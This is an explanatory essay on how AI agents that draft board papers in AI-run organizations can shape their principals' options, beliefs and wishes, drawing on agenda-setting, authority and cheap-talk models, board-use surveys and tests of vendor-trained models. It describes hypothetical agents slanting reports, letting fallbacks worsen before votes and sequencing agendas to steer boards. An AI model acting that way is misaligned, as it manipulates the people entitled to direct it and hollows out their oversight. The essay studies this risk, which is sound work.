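# Principals whose preferences are shaped by the AI-run organization they direct

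## Why a principal's approval can fail as a measure of drift

A principal is a person or body entitled to direct an organization, such as the owner of a firm, the board of a company, or the minister in charge of a department. The principal decides what the organization should aim at and which plans it may carry out, and leaves the rest to staff. In an AI-run organization, AI systems do most of the staff work (analysis, planning, drafting and execution), while people keep the formal right to direct. These people worry, as principals always have, about drift, which is movement of the organization's conduct away from what they direct. Measuring drift requires a fixed baseline, which is a statement of what the principals want.

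In practice, few people write down a full baseline. They ask the principals instead. If the board has seen what the company is doing and approves, they conclude that the company has not drifted, and if the board objects, they conclude that it has. This test of present endorsement measures drift against whatever the principals approve now, given the options and information they have. The test takes little effort, leaves principals free to change their minds, and does not put a third party in charge of deciding what the owners want. Research on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on people's values, has leaned on a similar idea. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), which argues against that idea, describes a cluster of views behind the field's dominant practice, including the view that an AI system is aligned with a single principal when it satisfies that person's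 preferences as fully as it can.

### The circle

A principal's approval can measure drift only if it forms independently of the organization. That independence is doubtful when AI systems inside the organization draft the options, write the briefings and frame the choices on which the principals vote. A gap between conduct and wishes can close because the conduct moved toward the wishes or because the wishes moved toward the conduct, and the size of the gap does not show which happened. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that most alignment work treats preferences as a target outside the AI system, although the system helps form them. Satisfying people's expressed preferences is therefore not enough, on its own, to show that a system respects people rather than shapes what they want. Shaping here means any effect of the organization on its principals' options, beliefs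 or wishes.

How much damage this does depends on what approval is supposed to be. If it is evidence of what the principals want, its strength depends on how much more likely they are to approve a plan that fits their wishes than one that does not. As an invented example, suppose a board approves 95% of the plans that fit and 20% of those that do not. If a plan is equally likely to fit or not, the board's approval raises the probability that it fits from 50% to about 83%. If more persuasive briefings lead the board to approve 90% of the plans that do not fit, its approval raises the probability to only about 51%. Approval is strong evidence only if the board would probably have refused a plan that did not fit.

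Some people would go further and treat approval as the baseline, defining what the principals want as whatever they now endorse. By that definition, an organization that persuades its board to approve everything it does has not drifted, and no observation could show otherwise.

### Formal and real authority

Economists had worked out part of this problem long before organizations used AI agents. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. A principal can always overrule a subordinate, but will hold back if the subordinate knows much more and their interests are not too far apart.

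Their model has a principal and an agent facing several projects that look alike at the start. Each can spend effort on finding out what the projects would yield. The principal succeeds with probability $E$ and the agent with probability $e$. An informed principal picks her favourite project, which is worth $B$ to her. If only the agent is informed, he recommends his own favourite, which is worth $\alpha B$ to her on average, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests agree. She accepts it, because $\alpha B$ is better than nothing and a project picked blind could be ruinous. With $g(E)$ as the cost of her effort, her expected payoff is

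$$EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E).$$

She holds formal authority in every case. The agent holds real authority in a share $(1-E)e$ of them.

In this model, the principal approves a proposal because approval is her best move, and nobody is lazy or deceived. Her approval shows only that the proposal beats inaction on average, not that she would have chosen that project had she known what the agent knew.

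The model also gives a reason to expect more of this as staff improve. The principal's marginal gain from raising her own chance of being informed is $(1-\alpha e)B$. With $\alpha$ at 0.8, this gain is $0.6B$ if the agent is informed half the time, but only $0.24B$ if the agent is informed 95% of the time. Her incentive to investigate falls by more than half, although the agent's interests are no closer to hers. AI systems that brought a worked-out proposal to every board meeting would weaken the board's incentive to investigate in the same way, even if they were perfectly honest.

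Aghion and Tirole also show that principals learn less about each activity when they have many to oversee, and investigate less when a decision is urgent. They remark that company directors who get involved only when the documents arrive usually have to rubber-stamp the annual report. Boards are badly placed to do more because, as the International Bar Association's *The rise of AI board members* points out, they depend on management for almost all their operational information. The same article suggests that AI could help, because directors could use it to analyse markets and public filings for themselves. A count of vetoes doesn't show who is in control, because a board that never refuses anything may be a rubber stamp, or its staff may know its preferences so well that they never send up a proposal it would reject.

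Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to companies that buy AI models for decision support. In Park's account, an AI system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the sign-off. I expect few managers would notice when this happened, since they would still be signing off on decisions.

The 1997 model understates the present problem in one respect, because its principal knows throughout what she values. She may lose control of the project, but $B$ stays fixed, so an auditor who later gave her all the facts could find out how much worse off the loss of control had left her. If the organization also changes what she values, the auditor has no fixed standard for that comparison.

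### The freight company

An invented case helps distinguish these possibilities. A seven-person board directs a freight company whose AI agents do the planning and write the board papers. In year one, the board resolves to keep all twelve regional depots open, even at a cost to profit. In year three, after two years of reading the agents' papers, the directors vote six to one to close eight of the depots.

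The board told the company to close the depots, so the closures show no drift when measured by the board's current approval. But they look like a clear departure from what the principals wanted in the year-one resolution.

The board may have learned something, perhaps that customers had moved or that the depots cost several times what anyone supposed in year one. Had the directors known this at the outset, they would have voted to close the depots then. Or the agents may have steered the board, for example by reporting each depot's losses every quarter and seldom mentioning the customers who relied on it. Both could easily be true, since a paper can be accurate in every figure and still be slanted. Because the directors accepted a cost to profit in the wording of the first resolution, a paper showing merely that the depots lose money gives them no new information, though the size of the loss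 could.

The minutes would be the same in all of these histories. Questioning the six directors would not help much either, because a director who had learned and one who had been steered by the papers would both sincerely say that the facts had persuaded them.

### Options, beliefs and wishes

An organization can change its principals' votes by changing the options they see. If a board paper offers only a choice between closing eight depots and closing all twelve, a director who would rather close two never gets to vote for that, even though her beliefs and wishes have not changed. There is already a large body of theory on agenda control. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues that AI adds the ability to organize the field of possibilities before the moment of choice, so that the outcome seems to express the person's own agency. The person may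 feel no pressure. Ji's argument is philosophical and mostly concerns individuals choosing a career or a course of life, but a board that receives a finished paper is in much the same position.

The agents can also shape the directors' beliefs. Suppose they forecast that traffic through the depots will halve, and the directors vote on that basis. If the forecast is sound, the agents have properly informed the directors, as a briefing should.

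Two years of board papers that file the depots under "legacy costs" might also change what the directors want, leaving them caring less about the regions even if the papers contain no false statements. This is not always easy to detect. Kanwal and Tran treat preferences as layered, with short-term wants, instrumental goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values all present at once and sometimes in conflict. If the directors wanted depots as a means to reliable regional service, and the agents found a better means, the directors could reverse their vote without changing their underlying wish. If they wanted depots because they thought of the company as belonging to those regions, the same reversal means a deeper preference has changed.

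These problems need different remedies. Someone can add a missing option or correct a false belief, and then ask the board to vote again. But if the organization has changed what the board wants, the board will vote the same way even after both corrections.

None of this requires intent by the AI systems or anyone else. An agent that condenses four hundred pages into twelve has to leave things out. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that developers who train AI systems on human approval may end up rewarding influence over that approval. The company that sells the model can also introduce a bias. Park tested four models on business decisions, including one open model before and after the training that vendors use to instil values such as honesty and harm avoidance. After that training, the model was much less able to change its recommendation when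 the circumstances of the case gave it legitimate reason to. In ranking tasks, the training also shifted the weights the model gave to different stakeholders rather than evening them out. A freight board whose papers came from such a model could adopt a view of how much regional customers matter that nobody in the freight company had chosen. These scenario experiments show bias in the models' recommendations, but they do not establish whether boards adopt it.

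Shaping a principal's preferences is not wrong in itself. Schools and good advisers shape people's preferences on purpose, and a board that its staff could never influence would be a bad board. Rejecting every approval that the organization influenced would not help, because that would rule out nearly all of them.

### How far this has gone

There is some evidence that people in charge are already inclined to defer to AI. In August 2026 Charter, a workplace research and media company, surveyed 5,002 US office workers who use AI at work. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8% of the 503 executives and 34.8% of managers said they trust AI more than their own judgment, against 16.3% of individual contributors, the employees who manage nobody. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports from the same survey that 81%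 of executives said they always or usually fact-check AI outputs, against 71% of workers, yet executives were 3.3 times as likely to use outputs they doubt. If that is right, an executive's sign-off does not always mean that they believe what they are approving.

The survey questions were about trust, and as Peck notes, the answers do not show whether executives follow AI advice in consequential decisions. The sample also excludes people who do not use AI, and most executives are not board members. I read the survey as a sign that high rank does not protect people from being swayed by AI, but it does not measure how many decisions AI systems have swayed.

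Boards are at an earlier stage, though they are moving quickly. *AI: Growth in Directors' Use Outpacing Governance* (Morrison, 2026) reported that 82% of 104 US public company directors had used generative AI in their board work in the previous six months, up from 66% in September 2025. *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* (Lang, Lien and Timmermans, 2026) drew 777 usable responses from board members. Of those who answered, 53% were comfortable with AI as decision support, but only 13% were comfortable with it as a decision-maker. Among those who described their uses of AI, about 40% had it pre-read or summarize board materials and 32% used it in preparing agendas. The sample favours people already interested in AI, and Lang and colleagues treat the adoption figures as an upper bound. Still, as Aghion and Tirole would lead one to expect, directors guard the right to decide much more closely than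 they guard the preparation, which determines much of the outcome.

It can also be hard to find out what a board is relying on. Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) surveyed corporate secretaries, in-house lawyers and other governance staff about their companies' boards. Of those at public companies, 71% did not know whether their board had used AI for its meetings. Some comments suggested that management was using AI to prepare the board's materials.

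*Atria Dawn* (2026) describes a team that built an AI model using AI agents in nearly all its tasks. In decisions about methods and parameters, AI proposed 64.6% of the options and humans made 85.5% of the final choices. The developers take this as a sign that authority stayed with people, which is correct about formal authority. But agents took a median of 11 actions for each instruction from a person at the start of a four-week period and 28.5 by the end, so each decision depended on more work than one person could inspect closely, and the developers fear that people may end up as reviewers who can only say "yes". Agents proposed only 16.9% of the project's goals. The count of agent actions comes from the agents' logs, but the shares of proposals and choices come from participants' reports about their own work. These figures cover a single project, and agents might propose a larger share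 of the goals in an organization whose board gets its strategy papers from them.

This raises the questions of when principals' present endorsement stops being valid evidence of what they want, and what could replace it. The freight board's year-one resolution is an obvious candidate, but enforcing it would mean telling seven people that they are not allowed to change their minds, even though they may have had good reason to.

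## Control over the options a principal sees

An agenda setter decides which proposals a principal may choose between, and can lead her to choose something far from what she wants without changing her preferences. In an AI-run organization, this role often falls to the agents that draft the board paper.

### Take it or leave it

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much this power is worth. They considered referendums in which a school district or highway department proposes one budget, which voters can approve or reject but not amend. If they reject it, a fallback takes effect, such as last year's budget or no budget at all.

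The same reasoning works for a single principal. Suppose an owner would ideally spend 10 on her depots, and her loss is the distance between actual spending and 10. The setter knows this and wants her to spend as much as possible. She accepts any proposal that leaves her no worse off than the fallback $q$. If $q$ is below 10, the highest proposal $x$ she will accept satisfies

$$x - 10 = 10 - q, \quad \text{so} \quad x = 20 - q.$$

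| Fallback | Her loss if she refuses | Highest proposal she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 0 | 10 | 20 |

Her preferred level of spending is 10 in every row. Yet she would approve 20 in a year when the fallback was 0, and refuse 13 in a year when it was 8. Anyone who inferred her preferences from her votes would wrongly conclude that she had come to want less spending.

A worse fallback strengthens the setter because the principal will accept a worse proposal to avoid it. The setter takes the whole benefit of the deal, leaving the principal as badly off as if she had refused. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. Since the old bridge comes down when the new one is built, its condition does not affect the best size for the new one. But the worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the department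 can get voters to approve.

Zero-base budgeting requires an agency to justify its whole budget from nothing at regular intervals. Romer and Rosenthal suggest that this may increase waste in programmes that legislators want to keep, because the threat of a zero budget helps the agency get more money. Reformers in the US Congress had hoped in the 1970s that it would cut waste.

This matters even if the setter is not greedy. If the agents' own ideal were 13 and the fallback were 4, they would propose 13 and nothing higher. The owner would approve that too, even though it is not what she wanted.

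### Who controls the fallback

In the 1978 model, the law fixes the fallback and the setter can't change it. Agents that run a company's daily business can change the owner's fallback by postponing repairs, letting a lease run down, or leaving a contract unrenewed until the week of the board meeting. If they lower it from 8 to 0 before she votes, the highest spending she will approve rises from 12 to 20.

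A freight company director who would rather close two depots will vote to close eight if the alternative in the board paper is to lose all twelve when the company's credit runs out. Whether the company could have avoided running out of credit depends on what happened in the months before the meeting, which the paper may not cover.

The agents can also describe the fallback as worse than it is, without changing it. An owner whose ideal is 10 will accept 16 if she believes the fallback is 4. If the fallback is really 8, approving leaves her 6 away from her ideal, when refusing would have left her 2 away. Here the setter's power overlaps with control over information, which can mislead a principal even when every option is available to her.

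A rival proposer changes the result more than a better fallback does. Suppose someone who wants spending as low as possible can also make a proposal, and the owner picks whichever is closer to her ideal of 10. Each proposer then gains by moving slightly closer to 10 than the other, until both propose 10. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether weaker competition would remove all of the setter's power. Two setters who both want high spending, and who don't care whose proposal wins, have no reason to undercut each other. A company that asked two copies of the same agent for competing plans might therefore get very little competition.

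### School budgets in Oregon

Oregon's school tax law gave researchers an unusually clean test. A school district could raise a certain amount in local taxes without voter approval, but needed a referendum to exceed it. The law based that amount on the district's spending in 1916, so it varied widely between districts for reasons that had little to do with current needs. In many districts it was zero.

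Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 Oregon school districts that voted on budgets in 1971. Their estimates support the setter model. Earlier work on the same elections had found that the setter's threat was strongest when the fallback was too low to keep the schools open. Some districts that failed to pass a budget did close their schools for several months. Voters also seem to have overlooked part of the state aid their district would receive whether or not a budget passed, so they thought the fallback was worse than it was. Ladha and colleagues find that this raised spending considerably.

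The same data show a limit to the setter's power. Only 69 of the 111 districts passed their first proposal, while 25 passed the second, 13 the third and 4 the fourth. A setter who knew exactly what voters would accept would need a second attempt only if he had gambled on a favourable turnout. School officials were guessing, and Ladha and colleagues found no sign that they learned from a lost vote. AI agents that had years of a board's minutes and messages to read could plausibly guess much better, and the board would then refuse less often and approve worse proposals.

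From 1987 to 1990, a new "safety net" guaranteed each district at least its previous year's spending in dollars, even if voters rejected the new budget. *The twilight of the setter* (Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal) found that this sharply limited the setter's ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. The reform only made the consequences of rejecting a budget less severe, and gave voters no new power to propose or amend one.

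Rosenthal (1990) concedes in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Its predictions depend on the rules, on what each side knows, and on whether voters look ahead. A board that can amend a proposal during a meeting is in a stronger position than an Oregon voter, provided its members know what changes to make.

### Boards that vote in sequence

A group has an additional weakness, because a majority can hold inconsistent preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose the freight board lets a committee of three directors decide whether to close eight of the twelve depots, share the depots with another carrier, or keep all twelve and raise prices.

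| Director | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | Close | Share | Keep |
| Brandt | Share | Keep | Close |
| Cole | Keep | Close | Share |

Ames and Cole prefer closing to sharing, Ames and Brandt prefer sharing to keeping, and Brandt and Cole prefer keeping to closing. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so the result depends on the order of the votes. If the committee first votes between sharing and keeping, sharing wins and then loses to closing. If it first votes between closing and sharing, closing wins and then loses to keeping. If it first votes between keeping and closing, keeping wins and then loses to sharing. In each case the option left out of the first vote wins, and the minutes record a genuine majority for it.

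Directors who look ahead can weaken this control, but only slightly. Suppose the agents want closing to win and plan to introduce it last. Brandt sees that a vote for sharing will end in closing, so he votes for keeping in the first round, and keeping wins. But the agents can instead put closing against keeping first, with sharing to follow. Cole sees that if keeping wins the first vote, it will lose to sharing, which she likes least. She therefore votes for closing, and closing wins.

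Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that cycles in majority voting can give an agenda setter enormous power. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) describes his conditions as majority voting and a rich set of policies. Two continuous dimensions, such as the number of depots and the price of a delivery, are enough for almost any arrangement of the voters' ideal points. Some chain of majority votes then leads from any policy to any other, so a setter who chooses the sequence can reach any outcome, as long as the voters judge each proposal without considering what will come next. If the policies lie along a single line and each voter prefers those nearer her ideal, there are no such cycles, because no proposal can beat the middle voter's favorite.

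Charles Plott and Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that was about to choose its fleet of aircraft. They had preferences about the fleet and a chance to shape the agenda, as they recount in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978). Earlier meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and the members, who disagreed strongly, were to settle the choice by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine concluded that controlling the agenda alone can, within some range of circumstances, determine a group's decision, but they added that nobody yet knew how wide that range was.

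### Several rounds

Economists long thought that far-sighted voters could hold an agenda setter in check, but earlier models mostly had the setter fix the whole agenda in advance. A setter who can wait to see how each vote goes may do better. Ali and colleagues study that case. In each round the setter proposes a change to the current policy, the voters accept or refuse, and the policy that survives the last round takes effect. Everyone looks ahead, and the setter can't make binding promises.

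Their example has four policies, and begins with Z in place.

| | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Agenda setter | W, X, Y, Z |
| Voter 1 | Z, W, X, Y |
| Voter 2 | X, Y, Z, W |
| Voter 3 | Y, Z, W, X |

If one round remains, the setter proposes Y, the only policy that a majority prefers to Z. If two rounds remain, she again proposes Y. The voters see that accepting it will lead to X in the last round, while refusing it will lead to Y. Voters 1 and 2 prefer X to Y, so they accept. If three rounds remain, accepting Y eventually leads to W, and refusing it leads to X. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W to X, so the setter gets W, her favourite.

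All three voters rank Z, where they began, above W, where they finish. None of them has made a mistake. They could have kept Z by refusing every proposal, but they cannot commit to that, and in the last round two of them would stop refusing in order to get Y.

The general result depends on a condition that Ali and colleagues call manipulability, which holds if, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another that both she and a majority of voters prefer. Given enough rounds, the setter then gets her favourite policy whatever policy is in place at the start. In the standard model, where voters prefer policies closer to their ideal, the condition almost always holds once policies vary in three or more dimensions. It also holds for any decision that the setter can bundle with payments to the voters. A setter who faces a simple decision therefore gains by attaching other business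 to it.

The setter has much less power if proposals can go on forever, because nobody can count on any policy being final. Ali and colleagues note that a setter would therefore benefit from inventing a reason for a deadline. A board that settles depots, prices and staffing together over three meetings before the financial year ends gives whoever writes its papers close to ideal conditions for controlling the outcome.

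None of this works on a sole owner with a consistent ranking, because she can always keep the fallback by refusing every proposal. The setter can influence her only by making refusal unattractive. The theorem also assumes that the setter knows every voter's ranking and that nobody else can make a proposal, and real boards can prevent those conditions.

### What AI systems put forward

These models assume a setter with a goal. An AI system can narrow a principal's options without one, if its training makes some recommendations much more likely than others. Park calls the range of recommendations that a model can realistically produce, after its vendor has trained it, its behavioural feasible set. Let $p_0$ be the model's probabilities of recommending each option when the prompt is neutral. The set contains every distribution $p$ for which

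$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_0) \le \kappa.$$

The left side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and $\kappa$ is the amount of movement the vendor's training allows. Suppose the model favours one of two options with probability $p_0$. Training can make the model indifferent between them only if $\kappa$ is at least $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln[4p_0(1-p_0)]$. This minimum is 0.51 if the model starts at 90% and 2.76 if it starts at 99.9%, so a strong default is much harder to shift than a mild one.

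Nobody outside the vendor can observe $\kappa$, so Park tested behaviour. The first study put 20 business dilemmas to the four models. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can keep producing and monitor the contamination, or halt production and find the source. One option in each dilemma fitted the values that vendors train for, and the other served a legitimate business aim. Park ran every dilemma 50 times with a neutral prompt, and 50 times with each of three added pressures: duties to shareholders, a financial crisis, and competition. The last column below shows how often a pressure reversed the recommendation when the model had at first favoured the vendor-consistent option.

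| Model | Dilemmas where it first favoured the vendor-consistent option | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before vendor training | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after vendor training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 |

In the second study, the two versions of Llama ranked five groups of stakeholders in eight decisions, 50 times each. Before vendor training, the model put shareholders first in 69% of rankings and customers first in 8%. Afterwards it put shareholders first in 28% and customers in 42%.

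A company might be glad that its adviser won't be talked out of halting a contaminated production line, but its board may not know which recommendations the adviser will never make. Park argues that better prompting can't solve this problem, but the experiments don't establish this. They used deliberately simple prompts on small models, and three kinds of pressure mostly failed to change the models' choices. The models also had to choose between two options that Park had written, so a model that would never recommend keeping the line open might still list that option if a director asked for every lawful course of action.

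A different kind of narrowing appears when AI agents choose on people's behalf. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) paired Facebook pages that 1,000 American users already followed, had GPT-4o choose one page from each pair, and compared its choices with random picks from the same pairs. GPT-4o leaned toward popular pages when it had no information about the user. It did so less when given a profile of the user, but its choices then covered a narrower range of topics.

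Their second study asked 348 people to pick films, books and podcasts from lists of 150, and had agents pick for them. The generic agent's picks were more varied than the people's own, but much more mainstream. The personalized agent's picks were less mainstream than the people's own, and were narrower by one measure of variety but no different by another. Agents narrowed their choices more when they picked items one at a time, or when they worked from a person's past choices of the same kind.

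If this carries over to companies, an agent that knew nothing about a board would tend to propose what most companies do, and one that had studied the board's votes would tend to propose more of what the board had already approved. This is a guess, since choosing a strategy is very different from choosing a film. More encouragingly, the second study found that having ChatGPT sort the lists made almost no difference to how unusual or varied people's own choices were, as long as all 150 items remained available, so leaving options out may matter more than the order in which they appear.

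### Asking for more options

A principal who dislikes her options can reject them and ask for others. This is a serious objection, because AI agents can draft ten more plans in minutes, where human staff might have needed weeks. But the number of options is a poor guide to how much choice she has. If the owner whose ideal is 10 and whose fallback is 4 asks for more options, the setter can offer 16, 18 and 19. She will pick 16, as before, although she will be recorded as having chosen from three alternatives.

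According to Bob Woodward's *Obama's Wars* (2010), President Obama complained in 2009 that the military had really given him only one option for Afghanistan. The military's paper for a meeting that November listed four troop increases: about 85,000, 40,000, 30,000 to 35,000, and 20,000. The largest was not feasible, the military had already dismissed the smallest, and the middle two were versions of the same plan. Obama knew something about the smallest because General James Cartwright, the second most senior officer in the armed forces, had worked on it despite his superior's reluctance to send it to the White House. On 1 December Obama announced 30,000 more troops, with withdrawals to begin in July 2011. He had won a timetable, but the number was close to what the military had proposed. Woodward relied heavily on interviews with participants, who had reasons to present their own roles favourably.

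Obama could object to the options he was given because he had military advice from more than one source and a staff that could tell a real alternative from a decoy. An owner who wants to spend 10 needs to know that 10 is feasible before she can insist on it. She also needs to know what happens if she refuses a proposal, because the fallback may take effect while she waits for a better one. A freight director who has never heard of sharing depots with another carrier can't ask for that option, but she can ask what else the agents considered and why they dropped it. This is better than asking for three more options, though she still has to judge whether their answer is complete.

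An auditor who wanted to use a principal's approval as evidence of her wishes would need to know what else she could have voted for and what she thought would happen if she refused.

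## Steering a rational principal through information

A principal can see every option and still choose badly if she is wrong about what each one would lead to. In an AI-run organization, she learns most of what she knows about these consequences from the agents. Economists have studied how much an adviser can influence a listener who reasons without error and knows exactly what the adviser wants, and they mostly use two models. In cheap talk, the adviser learns the facts and can then say anything, without penalty, to a listener who can't check it. In Bayesian persuasion, the adviser decides what evidence to produce before learning the facts, and then has to show the result. Both models, as described here, have a single adviser, and competition between several can change the results.

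### Cheap talk

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much an adviser reveals when messages don't directly affect either party's payoff. Their standard example fits an owner deciding how much to spend on her depots. The right amount for her, $\theta$, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only her agent knows it. If she spends $a$, her loss is $(a-\theta)^2$ and the agent's is $(a-\theta-b)^2$, so the agent always wants her to spend $b$ more than the right amount. Both know $b$.

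Suppose she believed the agent's reports. With $b$ at 0.05, an agent that found a need of 0.40 would report 0.45, and she would spend 0.45. If she learned to subtract 0.05 from every report, the agent would add 0.10. No correction works for long, because the agent can always inflate its reports to offset it.

This problem arises only if the agent adjusts its reports to how she reads them. If training has left an AI system with a constant slant of 0.05, regardless of how she reads its reports, the slant does her no harm once she knows it, because she can subtract it.

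An agent can be honest in vague reports when it would exaggerate in exact ones, because vague reports rule out small exaggerations. *Lecture 4* of Wolitzky's graduate course at MIT (2024) gives an example in which the right amount to spend can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. An agent that wants 3/16 more than the right amount gains by reporting 1/4 when it sees 0, since the spending then misses its ideal by 1/16 instead of 3/16. If it wanted less than 1/8 extra, the same lie would overshoot its ideal by more than the truth falls short, so it would be honest. When the right amount can take any value, the owner and the agent can create similar gaps between reports by using only a few words, such as "low", "medium" and "high".

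In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its own behaviour, the agent divides the range into intervals and reports only which of them contains $\theta$. The owner spends the midpoint of that interval. An agent that finds the need exactly on a boundary $t_i$ must be indifferent between the two neighbouring reports, so its ideal lies halfway between the two midpoints:

$$t_i + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t_{i-1}+t_i}{2}+\frac{t_i+t_{i+1}}{2}\right).$$

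Rearranging this shows that each interval is longer than the one before it by $4b$. If there are $N$ intervals and the first has length $\ell$, their lengths add up to

$$N\ell + 2N(N-1)b = 1.$$

Since $\ell$ must be positive, $N$ intervals are possible only if $2N(N-1)b < 1$. When $b = 0.05$, the left side is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the agent can distinguish at most three intervals. With three intervals, the first has length 2/15, and the boundaries fall at 2/15 and 7/15.

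| Agent's report | Actual need | What the owner spends |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Medium | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

The owner spends 0.73 whether the depots need 0.50 or 0.95. Reports of low need are the most precise because an agent that wants more spending has the least reason to fake them.

Once $b$ reaches 1/4, even two intervals are impossible. The owner then ignores the agent's report and spends 0.5, although the agent knows the exact answer. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof of the interval result and repaired them without changing the theorem.

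The agent doesn't benefit from its vagueness. The owner spends 0.5 on average with or without advice, so the agent hasn't raised her average spending. The agent's expected loss is hers plus $b^2$, so more precise reports would make both better off. The agent would commit to telling the truth if it could, but it has no way to do so.

### Changing the conditions

*Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) adds a penalty for departing from a reference that only the sender sees, such as an internal estimate or score. Without the penalty, the model reduces to cheap talk. With any positive penalty, however small, the sender and receiver can reach an equilibrium in which the receiver comes close to knowing the full truth. To reach it, the sender inflates its reports more and more and incurs the penalty for doing so. An AI system trained to avoid false statements might behave as if it faced such a penalty.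 But the reference is the system's own estimate, so if that estimate is poor, a faithful report will pass on its errors.

The limit of 1/4 applies to a single message that always arrives as sent. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) shows that if messages sometimes go astray, the sender can convey some information for any bias below 1/2. These errors make the receiver's response to a low report less extreme, which suits a sender who wants a higher action. The benefit can be tiny. With a bias of 0.1, an error in one message out of 126 reduces the receiver's expected loss from 0.0308 to 0.0300. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) shows that several rounds of conversation can also help if the bias is between 1/8 and about 0.35.

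A principal may learn more by asking an agent to compare options. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who only wants to make a sale. The buyer has no reason to believe him if he praises both, but can believe him about which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Likewise, an agent that always wants more money for depots might reliably report which depot needs it most, even if its advice on the total is poor.

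The information a principal publishes also affects what her adviser will tell her. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) considers a company headquarters that orders a study of future demand and then asks a regional manager about local conditions. The manager wants to expand more than headquarters does, especially when demand is strong. A good forecast therefore makes her account of local conditions less credible, even though the study contains nothing about them. In the paper's main example, a fully revealing study would let the manager draw five distinctions after news of weak demand and none after news of strong demand. Headquarters does better with a less precise study, which lets her draw either four distinctions or two, depending on the result. A freight board that shares an optimistic traffic forecast with its agents may likewise learn less from them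 about the depots.

### Senders who tell too much

In laboratory experiments, people reveal more than the theory predicts. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003, published in a journal in 2006), Cai and Wang paired students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then picked a number from 1 to 9 and earned more the closer the pick was to the secret number. The sender earned most if the pick was higher than the secret number by $d$, which both players knew.

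| Gap $d$ | Correlation of secret number and message: theory | Actual | Receiver's average points: theory | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 110.00 | 101.79 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 95.44 | 93.54 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 87.38 | 83.69 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 71.59 | 65.84 |

Senders revealed less as the gap between their preferences and the receivers' grew, as Crawford and Sobel's model predicts. But at a gap of 4, where the model predicts that messages carry no information, they still carried a fair amount. Cai and Wang attribute this partly to senders who always told the truth and receivers who always believed the messages. Cai and Wang saw no clear sign of learning in a session of 31 rounds. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar behaviour among Taiwanese subjects.

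The extra honesty didn't help the receivers. At a gap of 4, a receiver who ignored every message and always picked 5 could expect 71.59 points, nearly six more than receivers earned. Senders earned 36.89 points, more than the predicted 29.46. The messages contained some truth, but the receivers relied on them too heavily.

This makes it risky to judge an adviser by how often it is honest. A board might find its agents' reports broadly accurate, come to trust them, and end up worse off than if it had ignored them. It could also make the opposite mistake and discount an honest agent's reports as if the agent were strategic.

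### Asking or delegating

A principal who gets only vague advice can hand over the decision instead. If the owner asks the agent and then decides for herself, her expected loss with $N$ intervals is

$$\frac{1}{12N^2} + \frac{(N^2-1)\,b^2}{3}.$$

With $b$ at 0.05 and three intervals, this comes to 0.0159. If she lets the agent choose, it spends 0.05 too much every time, and her loss is $b^2$, or 0.0025. In this example, delegating is better than asking for advice whenever the advice would convey any information, because with two or more intervals the second term alone is at least $b^2$. She should keep the decision only if $b$ is above about 0.29, and she would then have no useful advice.

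*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) shows that a principal does better to delegate when the conflict of interest is small compared with her uncertainty, because she loses more from garbled advice than from a slightly biased decision. Dessein also found that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict is extreme. Boards that receive finished plans and can refuse them have something close to this kind of veto.

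The result depends on the agent already knowing the facts. Deimen and Szalay (2017) let the expert choose what to find out. An expert who will make the decision learns what serves himself, but one who has to convince the principal knows that she will discount advice based on such information. In some problems he therefore gathers information that is equally useful to both of them, and the principal does better by asking for his advice than by delegating the decision. AI agents usually choose which data to retrieve and which analyses to run, so this exception could matter a great deal in their case.

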